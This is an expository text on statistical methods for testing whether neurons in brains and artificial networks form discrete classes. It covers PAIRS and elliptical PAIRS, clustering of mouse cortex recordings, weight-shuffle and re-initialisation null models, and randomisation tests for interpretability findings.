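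They defined the distance between two cells as the average information that a short stretch of response gives about which cell produced it. Starting with every cell on its own, they repeatedly merged the two closest groups. The result suggested seven groups, five of them within the large traditional type. The grouping was stable, since changing the length and time resolution of the responses moved at most one cell. But the table of distances showed no sharp borders between the five subgroups.

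They then split each cell's data into two "siblings" with 50 repeats each and clustered the 42 half-cells. Every half-cell's nearest neighbour was its sibling, and siblings merged first in all but one case. The rest of the tree stayed the same. Distances between siblings were clearly smaller than distances between different cells, which formed a continuous range. About three spikes, on average, were enough to tell apart more than 80 per cent of pairs of cells.

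The siblings show that cells within a subgroup differ by more than noise. This doesn't settle whether the subgroups are classes, because members of a well-separated class can also differ from one another. A sample of 21 cells also can't show whether the regions between subgroups would fill up in a larger sample, and Schneidman and colleagues leave open the possibility of a continuum of unique cells.

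A researcher could run the same test on a language model by splitting the text in half and computing each neuron's activation statistics separately on each half. If the two results for one neuron are further apart than neighbouring neurons are from each other, the table is too noisy to reveal a narrow gap, and more text may help. Properties computed from the weights have no such sampling error, so any difference in them between two neurons is real.

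## Nearest-neighbour tests of neurons' response profiles

Nearest-neighbour tests measure how close each neuron's response profile is to the profiles most like it, and compare these distances with those in a random population. If neurons fall into discrete classes, many should have closer neighbours than expected by chance. Unlike clustering algorithms, these tests do not divide the neurons into groups. Neuroscientists developed the two tests described here, PAIRS and elliptical PAIRS, for biological neurons recorded while an animal performs a task.

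### From responses to directions

*The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which an animal hears a tone and moves left or right according to its pitch. A correct move earns a larger reward on the left in some trials and on the right in others. A regression over many trials gives neuron $i$ two tuning coefficients, $\beta_{i1}$ for the pitch and $\beta_{i2}$ for the side with the larger reward. The pair $\boldsymbol{\beta}_i = (\beta_{i1}, \beta_{i2})$ is the neuron's response profile. A neuron that responds only to pitch lies on the first axis. One that responds to both variables lies between the axes and has what neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. Kaufman and colleagues call a population categorical if the profiles form distinct clusters and category-free if they do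 not, and expect real populations to fall somewhere between these extremes.

Two neurons with the profiles (2, 1) and (4, 2) respond to pitch and reward in the same proportions, but the second responds twice as strongly. Nearest-neighbour tests treat them as identical because they compare only the angle between profiles,

$$\cos\theta_{ij} = \frac{\boldsymbol{\beta}_i \cdot \boldsymbol{\beta}_j}{|\boldsymbol{\beta}_i|\,|\boldsymbol{\beta}_j|}.$$

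The length of a profile depends partly on how much the neuron fires, while its direction gives the mix of variables that drives the neuron. Ignoring length merges groups that differ only in response strength. For example, the division between responsive and unresponsive neurons that Blanchard and colleagues found with a mixture model would disappear. Neurons that hardly respond to anything still have a direction, but it is mostly noise.

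### PAIRS

Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland introduced the Projection Angle Index of Response Similarity (PAIRS) in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making* (2014). The test has four steps:

1. Reduce the table of response profiles to a few dimensions, usually with a principal component analysis.
2. For each neuron, find the few neurons at the smallest angles to it and average those angles.
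3. Take the median of these averages over all neurons, $\theta_{\text{data}}$.
4. Draw the same number of random vectors from a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction, and repeat steps 2 and 3 on them. Many such draws give a typical median, $\theta_{\text{random}}$, and show how much it varies by chance.

The index is the relative difference,

$$\text{PAIRS} = \frac{\theta_{\text{random}} - \theta_{\text{data}}}{\theta_{\text{random}}}.$$

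The PAIRS index is about 0 if neurons' nearest neighbours are as close as those of random vectors, and positive if they are closer. Raposo's team found no categories of neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of rats.

With two coefficients per neuron, every direction is a point on a circle. For 1,000 random directions, the median angle to the single nearest neighbour is about 0.125 degrees, and the index varies between random samples with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The angle is much larger in more dimensions. With eight coefficients, the median is about 27 degrees for 1,000 neurons and 39 degrees for 100. A researcher with 100 neurons can then detect tight bundles of similar profiles, but can learn little about whether the directions between neighbours are empty. Kaufman and colleagues warn that all tests of this kind quickly lose power as dimensions are added, and they recommend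 using simulations to find how strong a grouping must be for the test to detect it.

### Elliptical PAIRS

In most populations, some variables affect neurons more than others. Suppose the pitch coefficients have a standard deviation of 3 and the reward coefficients one of 1, and both come independently from normal distributions. The profiles then form a single long cloud without classes. For standard deviations $a$ and $b$, the density of directions at angle $\varphi$ from the long axis is

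$$p(\varphi) = \frac{ab}{2\pi\,(b^2\cos^2\varphi + a^2\sin^2\varphi)}.$$

With $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, directions along the long axis are three times as common as in a round cloud, and directions across it are a third as common. Most neurons lie in the crowded directions, so for 1,000 neurons the median angle falls from 0.125 to 0.085 degrees. PAIRS gives an index of 0.32, about six standard deviations above zero, although the neurons form no groups.

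Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019) corrected for this in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*. Their elliptical PAIRS (ePAIRS) test draws the random vectors from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the real data. For the long cloud, the random vectors concentrate along the same axis as the data, so the index is about 0.

If classes are what makes the cloud long, matching the covariance also removes part of the signal. Kaufman and colleagues therefore describe elliptical PAIRS as the more cautious test for showing that variables are mixed non-randomly, and PAIRS as the more cautious test for showing that they are mixed randomly.

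### What a positive index shows

A positive elliptical index means that neurons have more close neighbours than they would in a Gaussian cloud of the same shape. It does not by itself show that neurons form classes, as a few populations on the circle demonstrate. The table gives indices for a single nearest neighbour in a large sample.

| Population | PAIRS | Elliptical PAIRS | Empty gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
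| Round Gaussian cloud | 0 | 0 | none |
| Long Gaussian cloud, 3 to 1 | 0.32 | 0 | none |
| Alternating 45-degree stretches, one kind 3.6 times as crowded as the other | 0.20 | 0.20 | none |
| Four evenly filled arcs of 72 degrees | 0.20 | 0.20 | four of 18 degrees |
| Eight evenly filled arcs of 36 degrees | 0.20 | 0.20 | eight of 9 degrees |

The population with alternating stretches is a continuum with dense spots, yet it has the same index as the two populations with real gaps. The index also cannot distinguish four classes from eight, because a neuron's nearest neighbours show how crowded its own surroundings are but not how many other crowded places exist. After a positive result, a researcher still needs to look for a sparse region between the suspected groups, for example with a dip test on the line between two of them.

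Nearest-neighbour tests detect patterns that some other tests of direction miss. The Rayleigh test, which Kaufman and colleagues also list, depends on the average direction. Four evenly spaced arcs cancel out in that average, so the Rayleigh test would miss them.

### Noise, duplicates and task variables

Noise in the coefficients usually hides groups, because it spreads their directions. But it can also create a false positive if the task variables are correlated. An animal that has learned the task nearly always chooses the side the stimulus indicates, so stimulus and choice are hard to separate. If two variables have a correlation of $\rho$, the estimation errors in an ordinary regression form an ellipse whose axes have the ratio

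$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}}.$$

At $\rho = 0.8$ this is 3, so 1,000 neurons that respond to neither variable would have a PAIRS index of 0.32. Elliptical PAIRS removes the effect, even if some neurons are noisier than others, because the noise level changes the length of these random profiles but not the spread of their directions.

Researchers often reduce noise by dropping unresponsive neurons, but the selection rule can make neurons appear to specialize in single variables. Suppose the neurons' coefficients on two variables form a round Gaussian cloud, and a researcher keeps every neuron with at least one coefficient more than two standard deviations from zero. A neuron on an axis passes if its vector is longer than 2 standard deviations, but one on a diagonal needs a length of 2.8. The remaining neurons are therefore about seven times as common along the axes as along the diagonals.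 Selecting neurons by how well the whole regression fits avoids most of this bias, and applying the same rule to the random vectors is safer still.

Duplicated units also create close neighbours. Software that sorts electrical signals into neurons sometimes splits one neuron into two units, and a researcher who records on several days may count the same neuron twice. If 1,000 rows contain 100 such pairs, the index in two dimensions rises to about 0.25. Researchers can exclude these pairs by looking for each neuron's neighbours only in other animals, in both the real and the random data.

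The choice of task variables also affects the result. Kaufman and colleagues give the example of a neuron that has mixed selectivity for the size and probability of a reward, but may respond purely to the value of an action. Units matter too, because tripling one column of coefficients turns a round cloud into the long one above. Standardising the variables makes their scales comparable, but does not make them the scales that matter to the animal. Researchers can instead use each neuron's average response in every condition. However, if they cut a continuous variable into many bins, the responses in adjacent bins will be similar, so the columns will not be independent.

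### Forty-three regions of mouse cortex

In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues applied a related test across the mouse cortex. According to SciTechDaily's *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible*, *Nature* published the study on 15 July 2026, with more than 14,000 neurons from 43 regions. The methods and results below come from the 2024 preprint, which has 13,733 neurons.

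The recordings came from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium whose members train mice on the same task. A mouse turns a wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen and receives water if it turns the wheel the correct way. In blocks of trials, the image appears on one side 80 per cent of the time. The regression had eight variables: the block, the side and contrast of the image, the mouse's choice, the outcome, the speed of the wheel, whisker movement and licking. Each coefficient varied over a trial, and Posani and colleagues summed its values over time to get eight numbers per neuron. They kept the neurons for which the variables explained at least 1.5 per cent more of the variance in single-trial activity than the average time course alone.

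They measured clustering with the silhouette instead of angles, so response strength counted too:

1. Run k-means with 3 to 20 clusters and keep the result with the highest mean silhouette.
2. If more than 90 per cent of a cluster's total silhouette comes from one recording session, remove that session's neurons from the cluster and start again.
3. Draw 100 artificial populations from a single normal distribution with the mean, covariance and number of neurons of the real one, and cluster each in the same way.
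4. Express the real silhouette as a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the artificial average.

The third step adopts the idea behind elliptical PAIRS. The step was needed because k-means also found groups that looked convincing in the artificial populations. When Posani's team sorted neurons from the primary visual cortex by cluster, some of the visible blocks also appeared in a random sample with the same covariance.

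Of the 20 regions with the required minimum of 50 neurons, only three were significantly more clustered than the Gaussian populations after a Bonferroni correction: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and the part of the primary somatosensory cortex that represents the upper limb. Five other parts of the primary somatosensory cortex were not, so significant clustering appeared only in primary sensory areas, but not in all of them. Across regions, the z-score tended to fall with distance from sensory input, as measured by position in an anatomical hierarchy (rank correlation −0.63). The correlation was nearly the same (−0.62) when the team used average firing in 16 conditions instead of regression coefficients.

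The positive results are modest. Posani and colleagues write that "even in these areas, the clusters are not well separated". Their null model is a single normal distribution, so it has the same limitation as SigClust's. The clusters in visual cortex do not correspond to visual features alone. Two followed the block, two followed whisker movement, and one combined side, contrast and choice.

The negative result for the primary motor cortex is informative because it is based on more than 500 neurons. Several other regions had barely more than 50, too few to rule out loose groups in eight dimensions. The search also started at three clusters, so it could miss a division into two.

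Posani's team found further support in the dimensionality of the population's activity. If neurons form $k$ perfect clusters, all the members of a cluster respond identically, so the responses to different conditions can vary along at most $k$ dimensions. For randomly placed clusters and $M$ independent conditions, the team derived an upper limit for the effective number of dimensions,

$$\mathrm{PR}_{\max} = \frac{M k (1+\sigma^2)^2}{1 + M + k(1+\sigma^2)^2},$$

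where $\sigma$ is the spread within clusters relative to the spread between them. With 16 conditions and four clusters, the limit is 3.0 if the clusters are perfect and 7.8 if $\sigma = 1$. In the recordings, regions with weaker clustering had more dimensions (rank correlation −0.75). High dimensionality therefore counts against a few tight classes, but it is compatible with loose ones.

### Clusters that appear when regions are pooled

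Posani and colleagues then pooled neurons from regions that had not passed on their own. The somatomotor group had a z-score of about 7 and the medial group about 5. (One heading in the preprint names the lateral group instead of the medial one, but the text reports no significant clustering in the lateral group.) The prefrontal group did not pass, but all the non-clustered regions pooled together did.

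The team's explanation is that regions specialise, so neurons from different regions have different typical profiles. In an interview quoted by Technology Networks, Posani compared the result to a map of voters, where areas that mostly vote the same way stand out from a distance but each contains a mix of opinions up close. If so, the clusters exist in the pooled table, but they largely reflect which region each neuron came from.

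Pooling can also produce a positive result when the typical profiles are identical. Suppose that in one region the pitch coefficients have five times the spread of the reward coefficients, and in another region the reverse. Each region is a single Gaussian cloud centred on zero, and elliptical PAIRS finds nothing in either. Together they form a cross. Its covariance is round, so the random vectors spread evenly over all directions while the real neurons crowd along the two axes, and the index is about 0.25. No gap separates the arms of the cross, which meet in the middle. A researcher who finds clusters in pooled data should therefore check how closely they match the regions and whether any remain when the null model gives every region its own mean and covariance. (Pooling the layers of an artificial network raises the same problem, which the next section takes up.)

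### The case for specialised neurons

The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* describes a heated session on this question at a 2023 neuroscience conference. Defenders of specialised neurons pointed to cells in visual cortex that respond to movement in one direction, and to frontal neurons that respond to confidence or reward. The first example shows that neurons can be specialised without forming discrete classes. If every neuron in a population responded to only one direction of movement, but the preferred directions evenly covered the full circle, the neurons would be specialised and still lie on a continuum.

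The frontal neurons are the stronger case for discrete classes. Hirokawa's team recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex of rats that combined sensory evidence with knowledge of how much water each side offered. Kaufman and colleagues report that elliptical PAIRS showed clear structure in these neurons' response profiles. Hirokawa's team then grouped the neurons with spectral clustering, which divides a network of links between similar neurons, and checked that the groups were stable. A regression that favours few non-zero coefficients indicated that each cluster represented only a few variables, such as confidence, reward size or the combined value of an option. The neurons that send signals to the striatum, a deeper structure involved in choosing actions, belonged specifically to the value cluster.

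That last finding is the most persuasive, because the clustering did not use neurons' projection targets. It shows that the value cluster corresponds to an anatomical difference. But the same finding could arise if neurons became gradually more likely to project to the striatum as their response to value grew, so the gap between clusters still needs a separate test.

Hocker and colleagues (2021) also found clear clusters in rat orbitofrontal cortex, but they could decode every task variable from each cluster separately. Neurons can therefore fall into groups without any group being dedicated to one variable. Kaufman and colleagues suggest applying the same decoding test to Hirokawa's clusters.

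In reply, Posani's co-author Liam Paninski told The Transmitter that studies reporting specialised neurons typically lower a single electrode into the brain, which can miss quieter cells that respond to many things. If those cells lie between the groups, including them could fill an apparent gap. Technology Networks reports that Stefano Fusi, another co-author, accepts that specialised neurons exist but calls them "the exceptions". However, the mouse study was also selective, since it left out neurons that fired less than once every two seconds or responded too weakly to the task.

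The two sets of results also conflict less than one might think from the debate. Only one orbitofrontal region in the mouse analysis reached the minimum size, and it had fewer than 75 neurons. The regression included neither confidence nor reward size, the variables that distinguished some of Hirokawa's clusters, so groups that differed only in these would have looked like a single group. Posani and colleagues name the simple, heavily practised task as their main limitation and think recordings from several tasks might reveal more clustering.

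## Shuffled and random networks as null models

A null model keeps some features of the real data and randomises the rest. Posani and colleagues, for example, kept the covariance of their neurons' coefficients and randomised everything else. Researchers who study artificial networks can also rearrange a network's weights, start again from random ones, or retrain the network on meaningless data. In the table, the first three null models randomise the table of properties or the cluster labels, and the last three randomise the network itself.

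| Null model | Keeps | Destroys | A rejection rules out that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random partitions of the same sizes | The neurons and the cluster sizes | Any link between a neuron's label and its properties | the labels have nothing to do with the properties |
| Each property shuffled separately across neurons | The distribution of every single property | All relations between properties | the properties are independent |
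| Gaussian cloud with matched covariance | Means, variances and linear correlations | Skew, heavy tails, curves and gaps | the neurons come from one normal distribution |
| Weights shuffled within layers | The architecture and each layer's set of weights | Which neurons the large weights connect | the sizes of the weights explain the result |
| Re-initialised network | The architecture, the inputs and the rule for drawing initial weights | Everything the network learned | the architecture, inputs and initial weights explain the result |
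| Network trained on scrambled data | The architecture and the training procedure | The real relation between inputs and labels | training explains the result whatever the data |

The last column doesn't include the hypothesis that the neurons lie on a continuum, so these tests can reject every hypothesis listed there even when the population has no classes.

### Random partitions lose to any clustering

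Suppose a researcher runs k-means with $k=2$ on 1,000 neurons whose values come from a single normal distribution. The two clusters have a mean silhouette of about 0.55. The researcher then randomly splits the same neurons into two groups of 500, 200 times. On average, a neuron is as far from its own random group as from the other one, so the mean silhouettes of these splits are all within about 0.01 of zero. The k-means silhouette is higher than all 200, which gives a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005, even though the population has no classes.

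Comparing k-means clusters with random partitions is unfair because k-means optimizes for tight clusters, while random partitions ignore the data. A fair null has to run the same algorithm on data without classes, as the gap statistic does.

Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) used random partitions as the control in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*. They clustered solutions rather than neurons. Eight language models each solved 3,800 problems from five collections, and the team represented each solution as a row of numbers recording how active the parts of the model were, along with a measure based on gradients. They reduced the rows to 20 dimensions, ran k-means with 5 to 12 clusters and kept the number of clusters with the highest silhouette. In all 40 combinations of model and collection, the clusters had a higher silhouette than all 200 random partitions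 with the same cluster sizes.

A single Gaussian cloud would also pass the test that Goudarzi and colleagues take as proof that their clusters are real. Their silhouette scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.32. Whether that is high depends on how many of the 20 dimensions carry most of the variance, so the useful comparison would be a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance, analyzed in the same way. For one collection of competition problems, all eight models gave five clusters, the smallest number the search allowed. A continuum or a population with fewer than five classes could produce this result.

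In another of the study's tests, two language models judged the five solutions nearest each cluster's centre. They found a specific shared approach, such as checking a finite list of cases, in 82 and 77 per cent of the clusters, compared with 6 and 11 per cent of sets of five drawn at random from other clusters. But on a continuum, five solutions from one small neighbourhood would also resemble each other more than five from across the whole space.

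In the last test, the team asked the models to solve the same problem by different approaches. Depending on the model, the solutions to 60 to 96 per cent of the problems fell into at least two clusters. When the team only paraphrased the problem, 70 to 84 per cent of solutions stayed in their original cluster for seven of the eight models. These rates are not directly comparable, because the first counts problems and the second counts solutions. For the smallest Qwen model, 28 per cent of paraphrases changed the solution's cluster. If requests for a new approach changed the cluster equally often, and independently of one another, about half of the problems would still fall into at least two clusters, compared with the 64 per cent observed. For Ministral-8B, the same calculation gives about 40 per cent, compared with the 94 per cent observed. The position of a solution therefore carries information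 about the approach, at least in some models, but none of the three tests measures whether the region between approaches is sparse.

### Separate shuffles flag every correlated continuum

The second problem comes from shuffling each column separately across neurons, which also weakened Onken and colleagues' comparison. In the earlier example, eight properties depend on one normally distributed factor, and any two have a correlation of 0.5. By Helgeson and Bair's formula, the best split into two clusters leaves 64 per cent of the variance within them. Shuffling removes the correlations, and the best split then leaves about 92 per cent. The clusters in the original data are therefore tighter than those in every shuffled table, even though the neurons form a single cloud.

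The p-value from this test is correct because the properties do depend on each other, but that dependence does not show that the neurons form classes. A Gaussian cloud with the same covariance also leaves 64 per cent within the clusters, so using it as the null model gives the right answer when the factor is normally distributed.

Some properties of artificial neurons are certain to depend on each other. For any distribution, the kurtosis is at least the squared skewness plus 1. Shuffling the skew and kurtosis columns of Gurnee and colleagues' table separately will produce some rows that break this rule and describe neurons that cannot exist. Likewise, a neuron with a high mean input will usually be active on a large share of tokens.

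Shuffling each property separately can also miss classes. If two groups differ in only one property and the other properties are independent of it, each shuffled table contains the same two groups with the same gap between them, so the real table looks no different from the shuffled ones.

### Shuffling a network's weights

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a trained network divides into groups of neurons with strong connections within groups and weak ones between them. It avoided the first trap by clustering every randomised network as well as the real one.

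They turned each network into a graph. Every neuron is a node, including the input pixels and the outputs, and edges join neurons in adjacent layers. The edge weight $A_{ij}$ is the absolute value of the connection weight between neurons $i$ and $j$, so the graph ignores signs. It also ignores biases. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, the nodes are the filters' output channels.

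The score for a division into 12 groups is the normalised cut,

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}.$$

Here $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total weight of the edges that leave group $X_i$, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum, over the group's neurons, of the weights of all edges at each neuron. Each term is the share of a group's edge weight that leaves the group, so a low n-cut means the groups are well separated. Twelve groups of equal size, chosen without regard to the edges, would have an n-cut of about 11.

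Finding the lowest possible n-cut is too slow for large graphs, so the team used spectral clustering to approximate it:

1. Add up the edge weights at each neuron to get its degree $d_i$, and put the degrees in a diagonal matrix $D$.
2. Compute the 12 eigenvectors of $D^{-1}(D - A)$ with the smallest eigenvalues. They give each neuron 12 coordinates. If the graph consisted of 12 separate pieces, all the neurons in a piece would have the same coordinates.
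3. Run k-means on these coordinates and compute the n-cut of the resulting groups.
4. Shuffle the entries of each layer's weight matrix at random and repeat the first three steps. Do this 50 times.

The p-value is $(1+b)/51$, where $b$ is the number of the 50 shuffled networks whose n-cut is at least as low as the real network's. If the real network has a lower n-cut than all 50, the p-value is about 0.0196.

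Most of the experiments used small image classifiers. The team trained some of them with dropout, which silences random neurons during training, or with an L1 penalty, which increases the training loss in proportion to the sum of the absolute weights. They also pruned networks by gradually setting 90 per cent of the weights to zero. The table shows averages over five training runs. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small photographs, and VGG is a larger convolutional network.

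| Network | n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Runs that beat all shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP on MNIST | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| The same, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| With dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| With an L1 penalty, unpruned | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional network on MNIST | 10.69 | 10.67 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG on CIFAR-10 | 8.19 | 3.82 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG with dropout, pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

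For the MLPs trained with an L1 penalty, the result depends on the null model. They are more clustered than untrained MLPs of the same shape, which have n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4, but not more clustered than networks made by shuffling their own weights, which have an n-cut of only 6.50. The penalty probably leaves a few large weights among many tiny ones, so shuffling creates small groups with hardly any connection to the rest. Filan and colleagues saw such groups in some networks trained with a penalty on squared weights. They retrained those networks until the n-cut was well above zero, so the results for that penalty come from a selected set of networks.

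A one-sided p-value can hide a result in the opposite direction. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of this work, divided each network into four groups and compared its n-cut with those of 320 shuffles. Of ten MLPs trained on CIFAR-10 without dropout, only one had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles, while five had a higher n-cut than all of theirs. Reporting only how many networks passed would count those five as ordinary failures, although their connections are less clustered than those of their shuffled versions.

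The differences can also be small despite a low p-value. Six large networks trained on ImageNet photographs all had p-values of 0.01 or 0.02 against 100 shuffles. ResNet-50, for example, had an n-cut of 4.125, only 1.4 per cent below the shuffles' average of 4.185. The shuffles' standard deviation was 0.001, so this small difference was still dozens of standard deviations. The result also depends on the number of groups. With two groups instead of 12, none of the 40 pruned MLPs tested was more clustered than all its shuffles.

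Even the groups that pass are far from separate. Their n-cut of 8.88 means that, on average, 74 per cent of a group's edge weight leads out of it, compared with 77 per cent in the shuffled networks. The groups also differ from neuron classes as defined here, because they contain neurons that connect to each other, usually in different layers, whereas a class contains neurons with similar properties.

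Shuffling a whole weight matrix also evens out the neurons' total connection strengths, because it spreads the large weights over all of them. A lower n-cut in the real network could therefore arise partly because some neurons have much stronger connections than others. The second null model for pruned MLPs partly addresses this by shuffling only the non-zero weights, which preserves each neuron's number of connections. The trained networks shown still had lower n-cuts than the shuffled ones, so the pattern of connections alone did not explain the result.

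### Training on meaningless data

A trained network may differ from its shuffled versions because it has learned something about the world, or only because an optimiser has changed its weights many times. To separate these explanations, Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on images of random pixels with random labels.

With 60,000 such images, the networks learned nothing and classified about 10 per cent correctly, no better than guessing. Before pruning, their n-cut was about 10.3, the same as for untrained networks. After pruning it was 9.34, and the average for their shuffled versions was 9.33. None of the ten networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled versions, and training for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 20 made no difference. So gradient updates without learning do not produce the groups.

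When trained on only 3,000 random images, all ten networks memorised every label and had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles. Their average n-cut after pruning was 8.75, slightly lower than the 8.88 for networks trained on real digits. This weakens the idea that the groups correspond to meaningful parts of the task, since the random data had no meaningful structure.

The team also found some evidence that clustering is linked to the task. They placed two digits side by side in one image and asked for the last digit of their sum, which allows a network to process each half separately at first. These networks had lower n-cuts than their shuffled versions, and the difference was clearer than in networks that saw the same digit twice and only had to name it. But training on a mixture of digits and images of vertical lines did not give lower n-cuts than training on either dataset alone. To claim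 that neuron classes reflect the structure of a task, researchers therefore need to compare the real network with networks that have memorised noise and fit their training data equally well.

### Choosing a null model for similar neurons

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, addressed the question of classes more directly. They grouped neurons within a layer by how similarly they behave rather than by their connections to each other. One of their similarity measures was the absolute correlation between two neurons' activations across images.

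They then searched for the grouping with the highest modularity, a score from the study of networks of people or web pages. If $\tilde{A}_{ij}$ is the similarity of neurons $i$ and $j$, scaled so that all the similarities add up to 1, and $\tilde{a}_i = \sum_j \tilde{A}_{ij}$ is the total for neuron $i$, the score is

$$Q = \sum_{i,j \text{ in the same group}} \left(\tilde{A}_{ij} - \tilde{a}_i \tilde{a}_j\right).$$

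The formula includes its own null model, the product $\tilde{a}_i \tilde{a}_j$, which is the similarity expected if connections formed at random while each neuron kept its total. Unlike the weight shuffle, this null model accounts for neurons with generally high values.

Lange and colleagues warn that a null model for random connections may not suit similarities between neurons. Connections such as friendships can in principle form in any pattern, but if neuron A behaves almost like B, and B almost like C, then A must also be fairly similar to C. This constraint alone can produce a positive score.

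A circular continuum illustrates the problem. If each neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus direction and the neuron's preferred direction, two neurons whose preferred directions differ by an angle $\delta$ have an absolute correlation of $|\cos\delta|$, given that the preferred directions and stimuli cover the circle evenly. Neurons with opposite preferences count as identical, so each group consists of an arc and the arc opposite it. Dividing the population into two, three or four equal groups gives a $Q$ of 0.137, 0.144 or 0.123. Maximising $Q$ would therefore favour three groups, even though the neurons are spread evenly around the circle.

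A positive $Q$ should therefore be compared with a second null model as well. The team trained 270 MLPs on MNIST with different kinds of regularisation and kept the 249 that reached 80 per cent accuracy. They also scored 500 untrained networks. Some of their similarity measures compare neurons by their inputs, and others by their effects on the output. Groupings based on different output measures agreed with each other, but much of this agreement also appeared in the untrained networks. Groupings based on different input measures agreed only after training. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence for learned classes unless untrained networks show less of it.

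To the team's surprise, dropout raised $Q$ more than any other kind of regularisation. The number of groups barely changed, but the neurons within each group became near copies of each other, perhaps because a copy can replace a neuron that dropout silences. The team suggests that these near copies may also explain dropout's strong effect on the n-cut. Training does produce them, and a comparison with untrained networks would correctly detect them, but a researcher might mistake them for specialised modules.

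### The dead salmon test

In 2009, researchers placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for testing many places at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many methods for explaining neural networks have a similar problem, since they also produce plausible explanations of random networks. (Sparse autoencoders are among these methods, as the section on features discusses.)

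The proposed remedy is a randomisation test that works with any method:

1. Run the method on the trained network and compute a statistic $T_{\text{obs}}$ that measures how strong the finding is.
2. Build $B$ null networks, for example by drawing all the weights afresh.
3. Run the complete method on each null network and compute the same statistic, $T^{(b)}_{\text{null}}$.
4. Compute
$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}\{T^{(b)}_{\text{null}} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1},$$
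where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The added 1 counts the trained network itself. If the null hypothesis is true, the trained network is equally likely to have any rank among the $B+1$ networks, so the false-alarm rate stays at or below the chosen level for any $B$. The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 null networks and 0.0099 with 100.

The experiments apply the test to probes, simple classifiers used to read information from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model, identified whether a film review was positive more accurately than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 re-initialised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. The other layers still contain the information, because much of it is in the token embeddings (the vectors that represent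 the input tokens) and survives random layers.

A third experiment built its null model by keeping the embeddings of Pythia-160m, a small language model, and randomising only the later layers. A probe for the coordinates of named places explained about 45 per cent of the variance from the embeddings alone and about 38 per cent after the last random layer. The probe did significantly better on the trained model's final layers than on these random layers. Re-initialising the embeddings too would instead have tested whether the whole model encodes more about places than a random one. Other possible nulls include partly trained versions of the network and random rotations of its activations (see the section on rotation).

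To test for neuron classes, a researcher could use the highest silhouette or the depth of the deepest gap as $T$. The researcher then has to choose properties, search for the number of clusters and exclude inactive neurons in the same way for each null network. A researcher who chose the clusters or the location of the gap in the trained network and only evaluated them in the null networks would fall into the first trap again.

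A p-value above 0.05 would give no evidence that training added to the separation, though the classes might still be real and come from the architecture. A low p-value would show that the trained network differs from random ones in this statistic. But training could also raise the silhouette by stretching a round cloud into a long continuum, so the depth of the gap is a safer statistic. Even then, the researcher should compare the trained neurons with a graded model that has the same correlations and skew, such as the factor models described earlier.

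### When architecture produces the classes

Even before training, neurons in a random network can fall into classes with empty gaps between them. Suppose every weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, and neurons have 256 inputs in one layer and 1,024 in another. The length of a neuron's input weight vector is then about $0.02\sqrt{256} = 0.32$ in the first layer and $0.02\sqrt{1024} = 0.64$ in the second. Within each layer, these lengths have a standard deviation of only about 0.014, so a histogram of both layers together shows two peaks about 23 standard deviations apart.

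The same can happen inside a layer if its neurons have different numbers of inputs. Some convolutional networks run filters of different sizes side by side and join their outputs. A three-by-three filter has nine times as many weights per input channel as a one-by-one filter, so with the same initial standard deviation, its weight vector has about three times the norm.

Inception-V3, one of the ImageNet networks that Filan and colleagues examined, is built from such parallel branches. Its n-cut was 2.91, by far the lowest of the six. The team attributes this to the architecture. The shuffled versions averaged 2.94, which supports that view because nearly all of the apparent grouping remained without the learned arrangement of the weights. A researcher who looked only at the trained network's score would have credited training with grouping that came from the architecture.

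### Keeping the layers apart

The layers of a trained network usually differ too, for example in how often their neurons are active. Testing all the neurons together can then produce classes that merely correspond to layers, as with the pooled regions of mouse cortex.

Pooling layers can also hide classes. Suppose each of 24 layers contains two equal groups whose means are 4 standard deviations apart, which gives every layer a clear gap. If both means rise by half a standard deviation from each layer to the next, the lower groups in late layers fill the gaps in early ones, and the pooled histogram has a single broad peak.

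The simplest solution is to test each layer separately, as Lange and colleagues did. A single test for the whole network needs a null model that preserves the differences between layers. Filan and colleagues did this by shuffling weights only within each layer's matrix. For a table of properties, the null model can give each layer its own mean and covariance, as it can for brain regions. Shuffling values across layers would give all the simulated layers the same distribution, so the test could reject the null model simply because the real layers differ.

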